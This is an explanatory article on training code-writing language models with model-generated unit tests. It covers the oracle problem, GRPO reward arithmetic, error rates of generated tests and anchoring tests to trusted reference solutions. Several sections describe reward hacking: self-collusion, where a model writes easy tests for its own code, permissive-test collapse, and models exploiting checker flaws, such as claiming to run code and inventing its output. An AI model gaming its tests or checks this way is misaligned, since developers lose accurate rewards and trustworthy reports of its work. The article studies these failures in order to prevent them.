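# Anchoring model-written tests with independent evidence when training models to code

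## What goes wrong when a model writes the tests for its own code

Developers train language models to write software largely by giving them programming tasks, running their programs against tests, and using the results as the reward that training is meant to increase. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers on this kind of training and recommend test results as the main reward for code generation wherever tests can run.

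Good tests are scarce and take people a long time to write. Several recent training methods therefore have a language model write the tests, and in some of them the same model writes both the tests and the code. This weakens the independence that made test results attractive as a reward. Masud and colleagues class rewards from compilers and test runs as independent of any model, unlike scores from a learned judge, which may drift as models change. Running a model-written test is still mechanical, but the expected answer comes from a model. If that model is also the one being trained (the *policy*, in reinforcement learning), it partly determines its own reward.

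### Unit tests and the oracle problem

A unit test pairs an input with an expected output. A program passes if it produces that output when run on the input. A *generated test* is a unit test written by a model.

In GreatFrontEnd's *Merge Overlapping Intervals*, for example, a standard programming exercise, the program receives a list of intervals and must return a list with no overlaps that covers the same numbers. Intervals that share an endpoint count as overlapping, so [1,3] and [3,5] become [1,5]. One unit test has the input [1,2], [2,3] and the expected output [1,3].

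Almost anyone can think up a test's input, but writing down the expected output requires solving the task correctly for that input. Software testers call whatever decides whether an output is right the *test oracle*, and the difficulty of getting a reliable one the *oracle problem*. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains the problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function returns false for 1900, and judging that answer requires already knowing that century years are leap years only if they divide by 400. A person can look that rule up, but for most real programs nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work.

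Language models have the same trouble. *Nexus* (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, write complete tests from the task descriptions in seven benchmarks, then sorted the wrong tests by hand. On six of the benchmarks, 80% to 91% of the errors were in the expected output and the rest were in the input; on the seventh, no errors were in the input. Much stronger models still write faulty tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), four models wrote whole test suites from a specification alone, and correct human code passed only 30% to 56% of the suites, depending on the model. One wrong test is enough to make correct code fail a suite, so the share of individual tests that are wrong may be much lower than those figures suggest.

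A wrong expected output is also hard to spot because it has the same form as a right one. Mughal and Bilal centre their review on this problem, noting that two assertions can look identical even when one encodes a written specification and the other a model's guess. They propose asking what one could cite to defend a test's verdict. For the interval test above, the answer could be the exercise's sentence about shared endpoints, a program that someone already trusts, or only the model's own reading of the word "overlapping".

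### How test results change the model

Training methods differ in detail, but many of the recent ones use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. For a coding task it works roughly like this:

1. The policy writes a group of programs for the same task, say eight.
2. A computer runs each program against the tests and assigns a reward, for instance 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it does not.
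3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the program's *advantage*.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that programs with a positive advantage become more probable and programs with a negative one less probable.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the advantage of program i, in a group of G programs with rewards r, as

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

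where std is the standard deviation. Further terms in the objective keep any single update small and hold the policy near a reference model. Nothing in the formula refers to correctness. It ranks the policy's programs against one another by whatever the tests report, and it has no way to notice that a test is wrong. It also needs variation to work with. When all the programs in a group pass, or all fail, every advantage falls to zero and the task teaches the policy nothing, a problem that Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroCoder*, handle by dropping tasks whose pass and fail results show too little variety.

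### A misreading that code and tests share

Suppose the policy takes "overlapping" to mean that two intervals share more than one point. Its program then returns [1,2], [2,3] unchanged. When the policy writes a test for this input, it uses the same reading and gives [1,2], [2,3] as the expected output, so the program passes.

GRPO then makes the misreading more common. Suppose five of the eight sampled programs contain the misreading and three are correct. The five receive a reward of 1 and the three receive 0, so the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each wrong program gets an advantage of about +0.77, and each correct one gets about −1.29, which is larger in size because correct programs are the minority. If all eight had contained the misreading, every advantage would have been zero and the misreading would have stayed as common as before.

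*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in the repair of existing software. For example, a function fails only when it receives an empty list. The agent overlooks that condition and writes a fix and a test that cover only the ordinary case. The fix passes the test, but the bug remains. Asking the agent for more tests may not help, because each one can miss the same condition.

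In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written for three benchmarks and had the model that wrote each program write tests for it. The model worked either in the conversation that already contained the faulty program or in a fresh conversation with only the task description. A test caught the fault if the faulty program failed it and the benchmark's correct program passed it. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when the faulty code was in the conversation and 25% when the model had only the description. In related comparisons with the code in view, prompting the model to reason step by step or check its own tests did not close the gap, and neither the number of tests nor the share of code lines they ran could explain it.

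The absolute figures are low partly because of the study's design. Konstantinou and colleagues excluded faults that more than half of the benchmark's tests exposed, and for each task they kept the fault that was hardest to expose. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than tests written with the code in view, yet they caught more faults. The tests written with the code in view reached the bug but asserted the wrong answer, which is what would happen if a misreading in the code were copied into the tests. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failing the buggy version and passing the fixed one. It also reports that reasoning models tended to produce more misled tests from buggy code.

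Writing the tests in a fresh conversation is therefore worthwhile and adds almost no overhead, but the tests still missed three quarters of the faults. The experiment does not distinguish faults missed because the tests lacked a good input from those missed because the model misread the task a second time.

### Permissive tests and self-collusion

Generated tests can also be unhelpful without being wrong. A *permissive test* is one that nearly any program passes. For the interval exercise, a test might check only that the program returns a list, or it might use the single interval [1,2], which a program could get right by returning its input unchanged. On their own, such tests give every program the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. The problem gets worse when the test writer is also being trained and is rewarded for how many programs pass, because a test that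 always passes then gets the highest reward. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, call the resulting drift permissiveness collapse.

*Self-collusion* is an incentive problem that can arise when one model earns reward for both its code and its tests, because easy tests then raise the score of its own programs. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, argue that a model that can see its candidate program will write trivial tests for it, since the reward for passing code offsets the penalty for weak tests. They designed their method around this risk but did not measure how often it occurs. The model need not intend to collude. Training reinforces whatever preceded a high reward, and tests that miss the bugs in the model's own code will tend to precede one. In the interval example, a policy whose programs mishandle touching intervals could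 drift toward tests in which no intervals touch.

These problems need different fixes, and fixing one may leave another in place. No longer rewarding the test writer for the code's score removes self-collusion, but the policy still misreads the exercise. Filtering out permissive tests doesn't correct the misreading either. The test that expects [1,2], [2,3] back unchanged isn't permissive, since it fails every correct program. A filter that looks for tests which split the sampled programs into passes and failures would keep it.

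### What makes evidence independent

If a model misreads a task the same way in its code and its tests, detecting the mistake requires information from outside the policy. *Independent evidence*, or an *anchor*, is a signal about correctness that the policy cannot alter and whose errors differ from the policy's.

A policy can alter the signal directly by rewriting the tests, deleting them or choosing which ones count. It can also alter the signal through training, if the updates that change the code writer also change the test writer. The condition on errors concerns the tasks that the policy gets wrong. Suppose a policy misreads 30% of tasks. If a test writer also misreads 30%, but independently, both will misread the same task about 9% of the time, and even then they may misread it in different ways. If the test writer misreads exactly the same tasks as the policy in the same way, the figure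 is 30%, and every one of those mistakes earns a reward. This second test writer is as accurate as the first, but it is no use on the tasks where the policy needs correcting.

A signal can meet one requirement and fail the other. Suppose the tests come from a frozen copy of the policy, whose weights stay fixed while the original continues training. The policy can't change the copy, and the copy isn't rewarded for the policy's score, so self-collusion is ruled out. But the copy came from the same training and interprets "overlapping" as the policy did when the snapshot was made, so it writes the same wrong test. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system, where one agent writes the tests and another repairs the code without permission to edit them. The agents have separate contexts and write permissions, but both can still misread the issue in the same way.

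Errors in the expected outputs of human-written tests are unlikely to match the policy's own errors. But if the tests are in a folder that the policy can edit, the policy can overwrite them.

Cuadron and Gupta ran an experiment that comes close to testing the frozen copy. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong, in a fresh environment and without knowing who had written each piece. They could write and run their own tests. Three OpenAI models each accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code, against 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. They also rejected only 14% to 34% of their own correct code, against 45% to 61% of other models' correct code. This looks like a general bias toward code that reflects the model's own reading of a task, rather than a failure to notice particular bugs. Either way, the verdict makes a poor reward because it depends heavily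 on who wrote the code. The pattern was weaker in other models. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code against 75% of other models', and four of the ten reviewers showed no clear difference. How far a copy shares the policy's errors therefore has to be measured for each model.

Independence also comes in degrees. Mughal and Bilal rank three ways of checking a program against other programs: a reference that someone developed separately rests on the strongest assumption of independence, a comparison among existing implementations on a weaker one, and a consensus among programs that one model generated on the weakest. They offer this order as a conceptual claim and did not test it. The main kinds of anchor for generated tests are these:

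- A *reference solution*, a program that someone already trusts, can compute the expected output, so that a model has to supply only the input [1,2], [2,3] and the program returns [1,3].
- Agreement among many sampled programs can stand in for a known answer, which removes stray mistakes but keeps any misreading that most of the samples share.
- A separate test writer, preferably a different model whose weights stay fixed, takes away the policy's control over the tests and may bring different errors.
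- A *property* is a condition that every correct output must meet, such as the rule that no two intervals in the result may touch, and a program can check it without knowing the right answer.
- Human-written tests carry a person's reading of the task, and developers can put them into the reward or hold them back to check whether a rising reward reflects better code.

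## Estimating how wrong the tests are and whether their errors are shared

Before choosing an anchor, a developer can measure how often the generated tests are wrong. This takes a few hundred tasks that already have a trusted way to tell correct programs from wrong ones, usually careful human-written tests. The policy writes several programs for each task. The developer then runs both sets of tests on these programs and counts how often the generated tests disagree with the trusted ones. These tasks don't have to be used in training.

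### Two error rates and one index

A *false positive* is a wrong program that the generated tests accept, and a *false negative* is a correct program that they reject. The false-positive rate, FP, is the share of wrong programs that pass. The false-negative rate, FN, is the share of correct programs that fail. Youden's index combines them:

J = 1 − FP − FN

This equals the share of correct programs that pass minus the share of wrong programs that pass. J is 1 for a perfect suite, 0 for a suite that passes correct and wrong programs equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong programs more often.

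Suppose a suite accepts 95% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones. Then FN is 0.05, FP is 0.40 and J is 0.55.

The sampled programs should come from the policy that the developer is about to train, since a suite can catch one model's mistakes and miss another's. Computing the error rates separately for easy and hard tasks also helps, because they can differ widely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, cites a checker that rejected 49% of the correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and under 1% on the easiest quarter.

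With 100 correct and 100 wrong programs, the estimate of 0.55 has a margin of error of about 0.1 if the programs are independent, but programs for the same task usually aren't. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 among a mathematics checker's failures on eight answers to the same problem. With that correlation, eight programs for one task provide about as much information as two programs for different tasks, so it is better to add tasks than programs per task.

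The trusted tests are sometimes wrong too. The survey describes a check on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, in which an extended test suite rejected programs that the original tests had accepted. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong. Someone should therefore read a sample of the disagreements by hand before attributing them all to errors in the generated tests.

### Why learning reverses when J is negative

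Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does to training with GRPO. Take one task, and let p be the probability that the policy writes a wrong program for it. A correct program earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FN, and a wrong one with probability FP. Their average rewards therefore differ by J. Subtracting the group's mean leaves that difference alone, and dividing by the standard deviation σ gives

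average advantage of correct programs − average advantage of wrong programs = J / σ

where σ = √(q(1 − q)), and q = (1 − p)(1 − FN) + p·FP is the share of all programs that pass. Since σ is positive, the sign of J alone decides which programs become more common. In the simplest version of the analysis, p changes at the rate −η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)², where η is the learning rate.

For the suite with a J of 0.55, suppose half of the policy's programs are wrong. Then q is 0.675, σ is about 0.47, and the gap in advantage is about 1.17, compared with 2 for a perfect suite. If 90% of the programs are wrong, the gap is about 1.10, compared with 3.33 for a perfect suite, so the same error rates shrink the gap by a larger proportion on hard tasks. Although 79% of the programs that pass are then wrong, the policy still moves in the right direction because a correct program is more likely to pass than a wrong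 one.

In the misread interval exercise, by contrast, both error rates were 1, so J was −1.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly flipped the test verdicts at rates they chose and ran the training five times for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

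| FP | FN | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. The theory also predicts that training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect suite, but more slowly. These runs can't confirm that because they stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still less accurate. The two settings with a J of 0.3 ended 1.4 points apart, and false positives did more damage than false negatives.

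The near-total loss at −0.1 may be partly due to the training software, which gave zero reward to programs that ran past the length limit. This adds false negatives and could have pushed J even lower. The runs also left out the term that keeps the policy near a reference model. According to the analysis, if the runs had included that term, a negative J would have made the policy worse than the reference model but would not have reduced its accuracy to zero.

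Rad and colleagues advise measuring J early, because extra computation cannot fix a run in which J is zero or negative. But their derivation is for a single task, and an average over many tasks can hide those where J is negative. An average of 0.55 could mean that J is 0.55 on every task, or that it is 0.94 on four fifths of them and −1 on the remaining fifth, where the tests share the policy's misreading. The labelled sample should therefore also be used to estimate the share of tasks on which J is negative.

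### When more generated tests help

Generating more tests in response to a low J can backfire if a program has to pass every test. When each test has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a suite of five rejects correct code 41% of the time. A common alternative is to prefer the program that passes the most tests.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this count becomes reliable. Their method, CURE, trains one model to write both code and tests, and the analysis needs three probabilities:

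- p_u is the probability that a generated test is correct.
- p01 is the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test.
- p00 is the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

The analysis assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. A correct program then passes a randomly drawn test with probability p_u. A wrong program passes it with probability p_u·p01 + (1 − p_u)·p00. The difference is

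μ = p_u(1 − p01) − (1 − p_u)p00

which is Youden's index for a single generated test. The term p_u(1 − p01) is the chance that a test is correct and catches the wrong program. The term (1 − p_u)p00 is the chance that a test is wrong and the wrong program passes it anyway.

If μ is positive, the probability that a correct program outscores a wrong one approaches 1 as the number of tests m grows, and the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μ²m/8), up to a constant. Halving μ therefore quadruples the number of tests this bound requires. If μ is zero or negative, no number of tests makes the count reliable.

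Suppose half of the tests are correct, and a wrong program passes half of the correct tests. Then p_u and p01 are both 0.5. If p00 is 0.1,

μ = 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = +0.20

and with 16 tests the correct program outscores the wrong one about 91% of the time. If p00 is 0.7,

μ = 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.10

and the correct program wins only about 25% of the time with 16 tests and about 9% with 100. The tests are equally accurate in both cases. What differs is how often wrong tests agree with wrong programs.

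Wrong tests and wrong programs usually disagree, because there are many ways to get an answer wrong. Wang and colleagues expect problems when tests are inaccurate, when the task is ambiguous and when the output is binary. The leap-year function's output is binary, so there is only one wrong answer for 1900, and a test and a program that both get it wrong must agree.

Ambiguity raises p00 when the program and the test share a misreading. In the interval exercise, a program with the same misreading as the test always passes, but a program that mishandles touching intervals for an unrelated reason might return something else and fail. If most of the policy's wrong programs for this exercise contain that misreading, p00 is close to 1.

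The condition can be rearranged into a minimum accuracy for the tests, which is easier to compare with a labelled sample: μ is positive when

p_u > p00 / (1 − p01 + p00)

In one comparison, Wang and colleagues rewarded the test writer only for tests that every correct program passed. The resulting tests had a p01 of 42.2% and a p00 of 14.7%, so μ is positive once about 20% of the tests are correct. A reward based on μ lowered p01 to 36.5% and p00 to 9.1%, which reduces the required share of correct tests to about 13%. In the example with a p00 of 0.7, the required share is 58%.

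These averages rely on the theorem's assumption that programs and tests are independent draws, so that every new test adds fresh evidence. But when a model misreads a task, most of its tests for that task are wrong in the same way. A p_u of 0.5 over a whole dataset could mean that half the tests for each task are correct, or that all the tests are correct for half the tasks and none are correct for the rest. On a task with no correct tests, μ is −p00, and generating more tests only makes the wrong program more certain to score higher than the correct one.

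To estimate the three probabilities, a developer can build a *pass matrix*, a table showing which programs pass which generated tests, for each labelled task. The developer uses trusted tests to label each program correct or incorrect. A generated test counts as correct if every correct program passes it. This rule needs at least one correct program per task, so someone has to supply one for tasks that the policy never solves. Leaving those tasks out would make the generated tests look better than they are.

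### Random errors and errors the policy can learn

The experiment behind the J table flipped verdicts at random, whereas a wrong expected output in a generated test is wrong every time a program reaches that test.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *random* if, for a given true verdict, it doesn't depend on the task or the answer, and *systematic* if it does. A policy cannot learn to cause random errors, but it can learn to produce whatever triggers systematic ones. As it does, the error rates change during training.

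Random errors do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on the 374 training problems of MBPP, each with three unit tests, and rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. They corrupted the matrix of pass/fail results for 16 programs on three tests by flipping single cells, all of one program's results, all of one test's results, or the entire matrix.

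The model scored 0.487 on the validation problems before training and reached a best score of 0.900 with clean rewards. When the entire matrix had a 20% chance of flipping, the best score averaged 0.896. It was 0.880 at 30%, 0.817 at 40% and 0.599 at 50%. At two fixed late checkpoints, noise of up to 20% lowered the score by less than one percentage point on average. But there were only four runs at 20% noise, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The noise left a penalty for badly formatted answers in place, which helps explain why the model still improved somewhat at 50%.

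Flipping the entire matrix negates every advantage in the group. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one, so it shrinks but keeps its sign as long as p is below one half. Flipping the results of individual programs changes their order within the group, which seems to do more damage. At a noise rate of 10%, the best score was 0.891 with entire matrices flipped, 0.893 with single tests flipped, 0.864 with single programs flipped, and 0.854 with single cells flipped. Three of these four scores are based on two runs each.

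These results are probably too optimistic for generated tests, because a stored test suite repeats its mistakes in every pass through the data. Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time a task came up, so a task with flipped verdicts in one pass would most likely have correct ones in the next. They say that their design does not model persistent blind spots.

Two further runs used more realistic errors. In each, a language model judge read every program and predicted whether it would pass each test, and these predictions served as the reward. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges differed in how often they erred as well as in the kinds of errors they made.

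Egashira and colleagues isolated the effect of systematic errors by planting them in a perfect checker. They trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, where the right answer is always known. This table gives pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt:

| What the checker got wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
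| Rejected a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid whatever the checker wrongly rejected. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

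Systematic false positives were much worse. When the checker accepted near misses, the false-positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50, so nearly every answer earned a reward and learning stalled. Rewarding answers that began with "Certainly" had a similar effect, since a model can begin with that word and still do the sum properly. Rewarding "python" destroyed the models' ability to do the sums, because they wrote code that they couldn't run and then invented its output.

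J would not have predicted this collapse. The checker with the "python" error never rejected a correct answer, so its FN was 0 and its J could not fall below 0. The derivation of J assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, but here one kind of wrong answer always passed. A likely explanation is that training can reinforce a way of answering but can't directly make the answers correct. At the start, careful arithmetic earned a reward about one time in five, while writing "python" earned one every time.

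A low initial error rate does not guarantee good training results either. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses only above the true answer, or only below it, it made fewer errors at first than when it accepted them on both sides. But training ended worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the one-sided reward taught the models to overshoot or undershoot. Errors that occurred only sometimes were less harmful. When the checker accepted "python" answers half the time, the models stopped exploiting the error.

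They also tried replacing the faulty checker with the perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker once every ten steps undid most of the damage where learning had stalled, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. The same patterns appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model. These experiments used arithmetic and errors that the researchers planted, so the percentages don't carry over to code.

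The mechanism plausibly does. If none of the generated tests for the interval exercise contains touching intervals, a program that fails to merge them but is otherwise correct still passes, so the policy earns no extra reward for fixing the error. This resembles the stalled runs. If a policy could earn full reward by recognising the test inputs and returning stored answers, the result could be more like the collapse.

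Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their 58 studies that the outcome depends more on whether the policy can exploit an error than on how often the error occurs. Random errors aren't always safe, however. They cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed after researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. They also cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. The developer should therefore measure the error rates before training and again during it, using fresh programs from the policy, and watch for a rising false-positive rate.

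### Whether errors add up across tasks

When code and tests share a misreading of a task, J is −1 and the task pushes the policy the wrong way. A few such tasks might not matter, because GRPO adds up the gradients from many tasks, often hundreds, before it changes the weights.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied this with mathematics problems. They compared the update from true answers with the update from majority vote, in which the policy's most common answer stands in for the true one. They split the majority-vote update into a part along the true update and a part at right angles to it. A change in the size of the parallel part acts much like a different learning rate. Only the perpendicular part sends the policy in a different direction, and its size relative to the true update, R, follows

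R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

- B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share of them with a wrong label.
- s_e is the typical size of the perpendicular error from one wrongly labelled problem, and s_g is the typical size of one problem's true gradient.
- ρ_e is the average alignment between the errors of two problems, and ρ_g is the average alignment between two true gradients. A value of 0 means no common direction, and 1 means the same direction.

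Errors with no common direction partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the batch size. The true gradients share a direction, so in large batches their sum grows almost in proportion to the batch size. So if ρ_e is 0, R shrinks toward zero as the batch grows, whatever the error rate. If ρ_e is positive, R never falls below ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g).

For example, suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02. With 256 problems per batch, R is about 0.22 if the errors have no common direction and 0.35 if they are as aligned as the true gradients. With 4,096 problems, R falls to about 0.06 and 0.30, respectively. The larger batch removes most of the misdirection caused by unrelated errors but little of that caused by shared errors.

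Wilson and colleagues then measured the gradients of five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They stored a compressed gradient for every sampled answer, so they could compute the update that any reward would have produced from the same answers. After correcting for the noise from sampling a limited number of problems, the cosine between the majority-vote update and the true update was between 0.997 and 1.013 on every model. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1. On Qwen3-4B, the errors on different problems were about as unaligned with each other as errors from a random reward.

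At batch sizes of 64 or more, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the majority-vote update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

They then corrupted the true rewards on purpose, in two ways that flipped about the same share of them. One chose answers at random. The other used the same rule for every problem, rejecting the longest correct answers and accepting the shortest wrong ones. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true update on Qwen3-1.7B:

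| Share flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When the shared rule flipped 30% of the rewards, the update pointed slightly away from the true update. Random flips at the same rate did not change its direction.

Wilson and colleagues call this equivalence local because they compared single updates from the same weights. The differences can accumulate over a whole run. After 20 steps of training Qwen3-4B on majority votes, the most common of 64 answers was right on 77.2% of the test problems, up from 74.7%. Training on true answers instead raised it to 84.5%. Across the nine steps they tracked, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Their training runs were short and used one model. These results therefore don't rule out later trouble with majority-vote rewards, including collapse.

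The measurements cover only mathematics problems with a single final answer, and generated tests may behave differently. If the result carries over, the harm from a misreading depends on how a developer uses the tests. When the tests choose among finished programs, a misreading shared by code and tests produces a wrong choice for that task, however well the other tasks go. During training, a misreading peculiar to one exercise could largely average out in a big batch. The danger would come from mistakes that recur across exercises, such as never testing an empty input or always leaving out the end of a range. Reusing the same tests over many passes weakens this averaging, and Wilson and colleagues expect problems when training returns to the same prompts until the errors on them build up.

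Their measurement needs only sampled answers and two sets of verdicts, so a developer could repeat it on the labelled coding tasks, comparing the update from the trusted tests with the update from the generated ones. An easier check is to read the false verdicts and sort them by cause. A large batch will probably average out most of the errors if 200 false verdicts have nearly 200 different causes. But if 50 of them come from test suites that never include an empty input, the policy is learning the same mistake from many tasks.

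## Taking expected outputs from a trusted reference solution

Most errors in model-written tests are in the expected output, so an obvious remedy is to use the model only to propose inputs and a trusted reference solution to compute the outputs. Programming contests suit this well because many human programs that passed the official tests are public, even though the host sites rarely release the tests themselves.

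The idea is older than language models. In 1998 William McKeeman described *differential testing*, which runs the same input through several programs that should behave alike (in his case, C compilers) and treats any disagreement as a sign of a bug. If people already trust one of the programs, a disagreement suggests that the bug is in the program that differs from it.

### From inputs to stored answers

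The procedure has four steps:

1. A model reads the task and writes inputs, or a short program (an *input generator*) that produces them.
2. Another program, the *validator*, checks each input against the limits in the task description and discards the illegal ones.
3. The developer runs the reference solution on the remaining inputs and stores its outputs.
4. During training, a computer runs each of the policy's programs on the same inputs and compares the results with the stored outputs.

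In the interval exercise, a policy that misreads "overlapping" can still write the input [1,2], [2,3], but its program now fails because the stored output is [1,3].

If the reference is correct, the inputs are legal, the task has one right answer and the time limit is generous, correct code always passes. The false-negative rate is then zero, so J equals 1 − FP and cannot be negative. If the policy's only mistake is the misreading, J is 1 when some input contains touching intervals and 0 when none does. When J is 0, the policy fails to learn the rule about shared endpoints, but it is no longer trained to follow the opposite rule. Training can still go wrong when J is zero or more, because a policy can learn to exploit a gap in the inputs.

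The reference also leaves the choice of inputs open, so self-collusion is still possible if the policy keeps writing inputs during training. The datasets described below avoid this by fixing the inputs before training starts. (Code-A1, by contrast, uses a reference to correct the tests of a writer that is still learning.)

The submitted program must also have no access to the reference or its stored outputs. It should receive only the input, and the comparison should run somewhere that the program can neither read nor change. Secure storage doesn't make up for weak tests, however. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training runs on coding problems with deliberately exploitable checkers. Many of the apparent exploits turned out to be genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the tests had missed.

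### Keeping the inputs legal

The makers of CodeContests, a widely used set of contest problems, produced extra tests by mutating existing inputs, as described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). They kept a mutated input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. Together with other filtering, the new tests cut the estimated false-positive rate from 62% to 4%.

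An input can be illegal even if 30 programs agree on its output. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model write validators for these problems and found that only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests obeyed their problem's limits. For instance, a mutation might set a number to zero when the problem specifies a positive integer. Thirty programs may all treat the zero alike, but another program could crash on it and still be correct.

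Correct code therefore fails the tests. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that on 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. Wang, Liu and colleagues ran 1.72 million labelled human submissions to 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of them, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions and at least 90% of the wrong ones. J on such a problem lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so training on it is useless at best. They attribute the rejection of correct submissions to illegal inputs and to tests that don't allow for tasks with several right answers.

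In their replacement, CodeContests+, one model writes an input generator and a second model writes the validator. The validator must first accept the sample inputs in the task description. When it rejects a generated input, it reports which limit the input broke, and the first model revises the generator. Checking the validator against the sample inputs catches coding mistakes but not a limit that the second model overlooked, so a few illegal inputs remain.

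The new tests accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones on almost twice as many problems as the old tests did. Most of that gain doesn't depend on the number of tests. A version with 25 tests per problem, a quarter of the old number, still met both thresholds on over 80% more problems than the old tests.

### Random and adversarial inputs

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, an early system of this kind for model-written code. Given the reference solution and some sample inputs, ChatGPT wrote new inputs. A program then mutated these according to their type, and the reference solution produced the expected outputs. EvalPlus turned HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, into HumanEval+, with about 764 extra tests per problem according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).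 Frontier models now have little trouble with HumanEval+. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) found bugs in only 3% to 12% of their first attempts on a sample of its problems.

Mutation works less well on contest problems, where inputs must satisfy many conditions at once. *Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with model-written generators on TACO, another large set of contest problems. With DeepSeek-R1 as the model, the generators' tests caught 95.6% of a collection of wrong programs, compared with 89.3% for the dataset's original tests and 66.2% for tests made by the EvalPlus method. The generators' suites still caught 94.7% after being cut to about 20 tests per problem, a fifth of their original size. But models wrote the wrong programs used for this score, and the same procedure supplied the programs that guided the cutting, so human mistakes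 might be harder to catch. The score also doesn't measure how much correct code the tests reject.

A generator can be random or adversarial. Random inputs can miss a bug almost every time. If a generator draws the endpoints of ten intervals between 1 and a billion, fewer than one list in ten million contains an interval that starts where another ends. About 13% of lists do if it draws only two intervals, with endpoints between 1 and 10.

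He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, combined several kinds of input to build HardTests, a dataset of 26,600 contest problems. GPT-4o wrote all of the following, at an average cost of 23 cents per problem:

- ten small inputs modelled on the samples in the task description
- a generator of random inputs within the allowed ranges, which they ran 20 times
- for tasks with distinct kinds of answer, such as "yes" and "no", a separate generator for each kind, so that a program that always prints "no" cannot pass
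- adversarial generators, for which the model first described plausible flawed programs and then wrote inputs to defeat them

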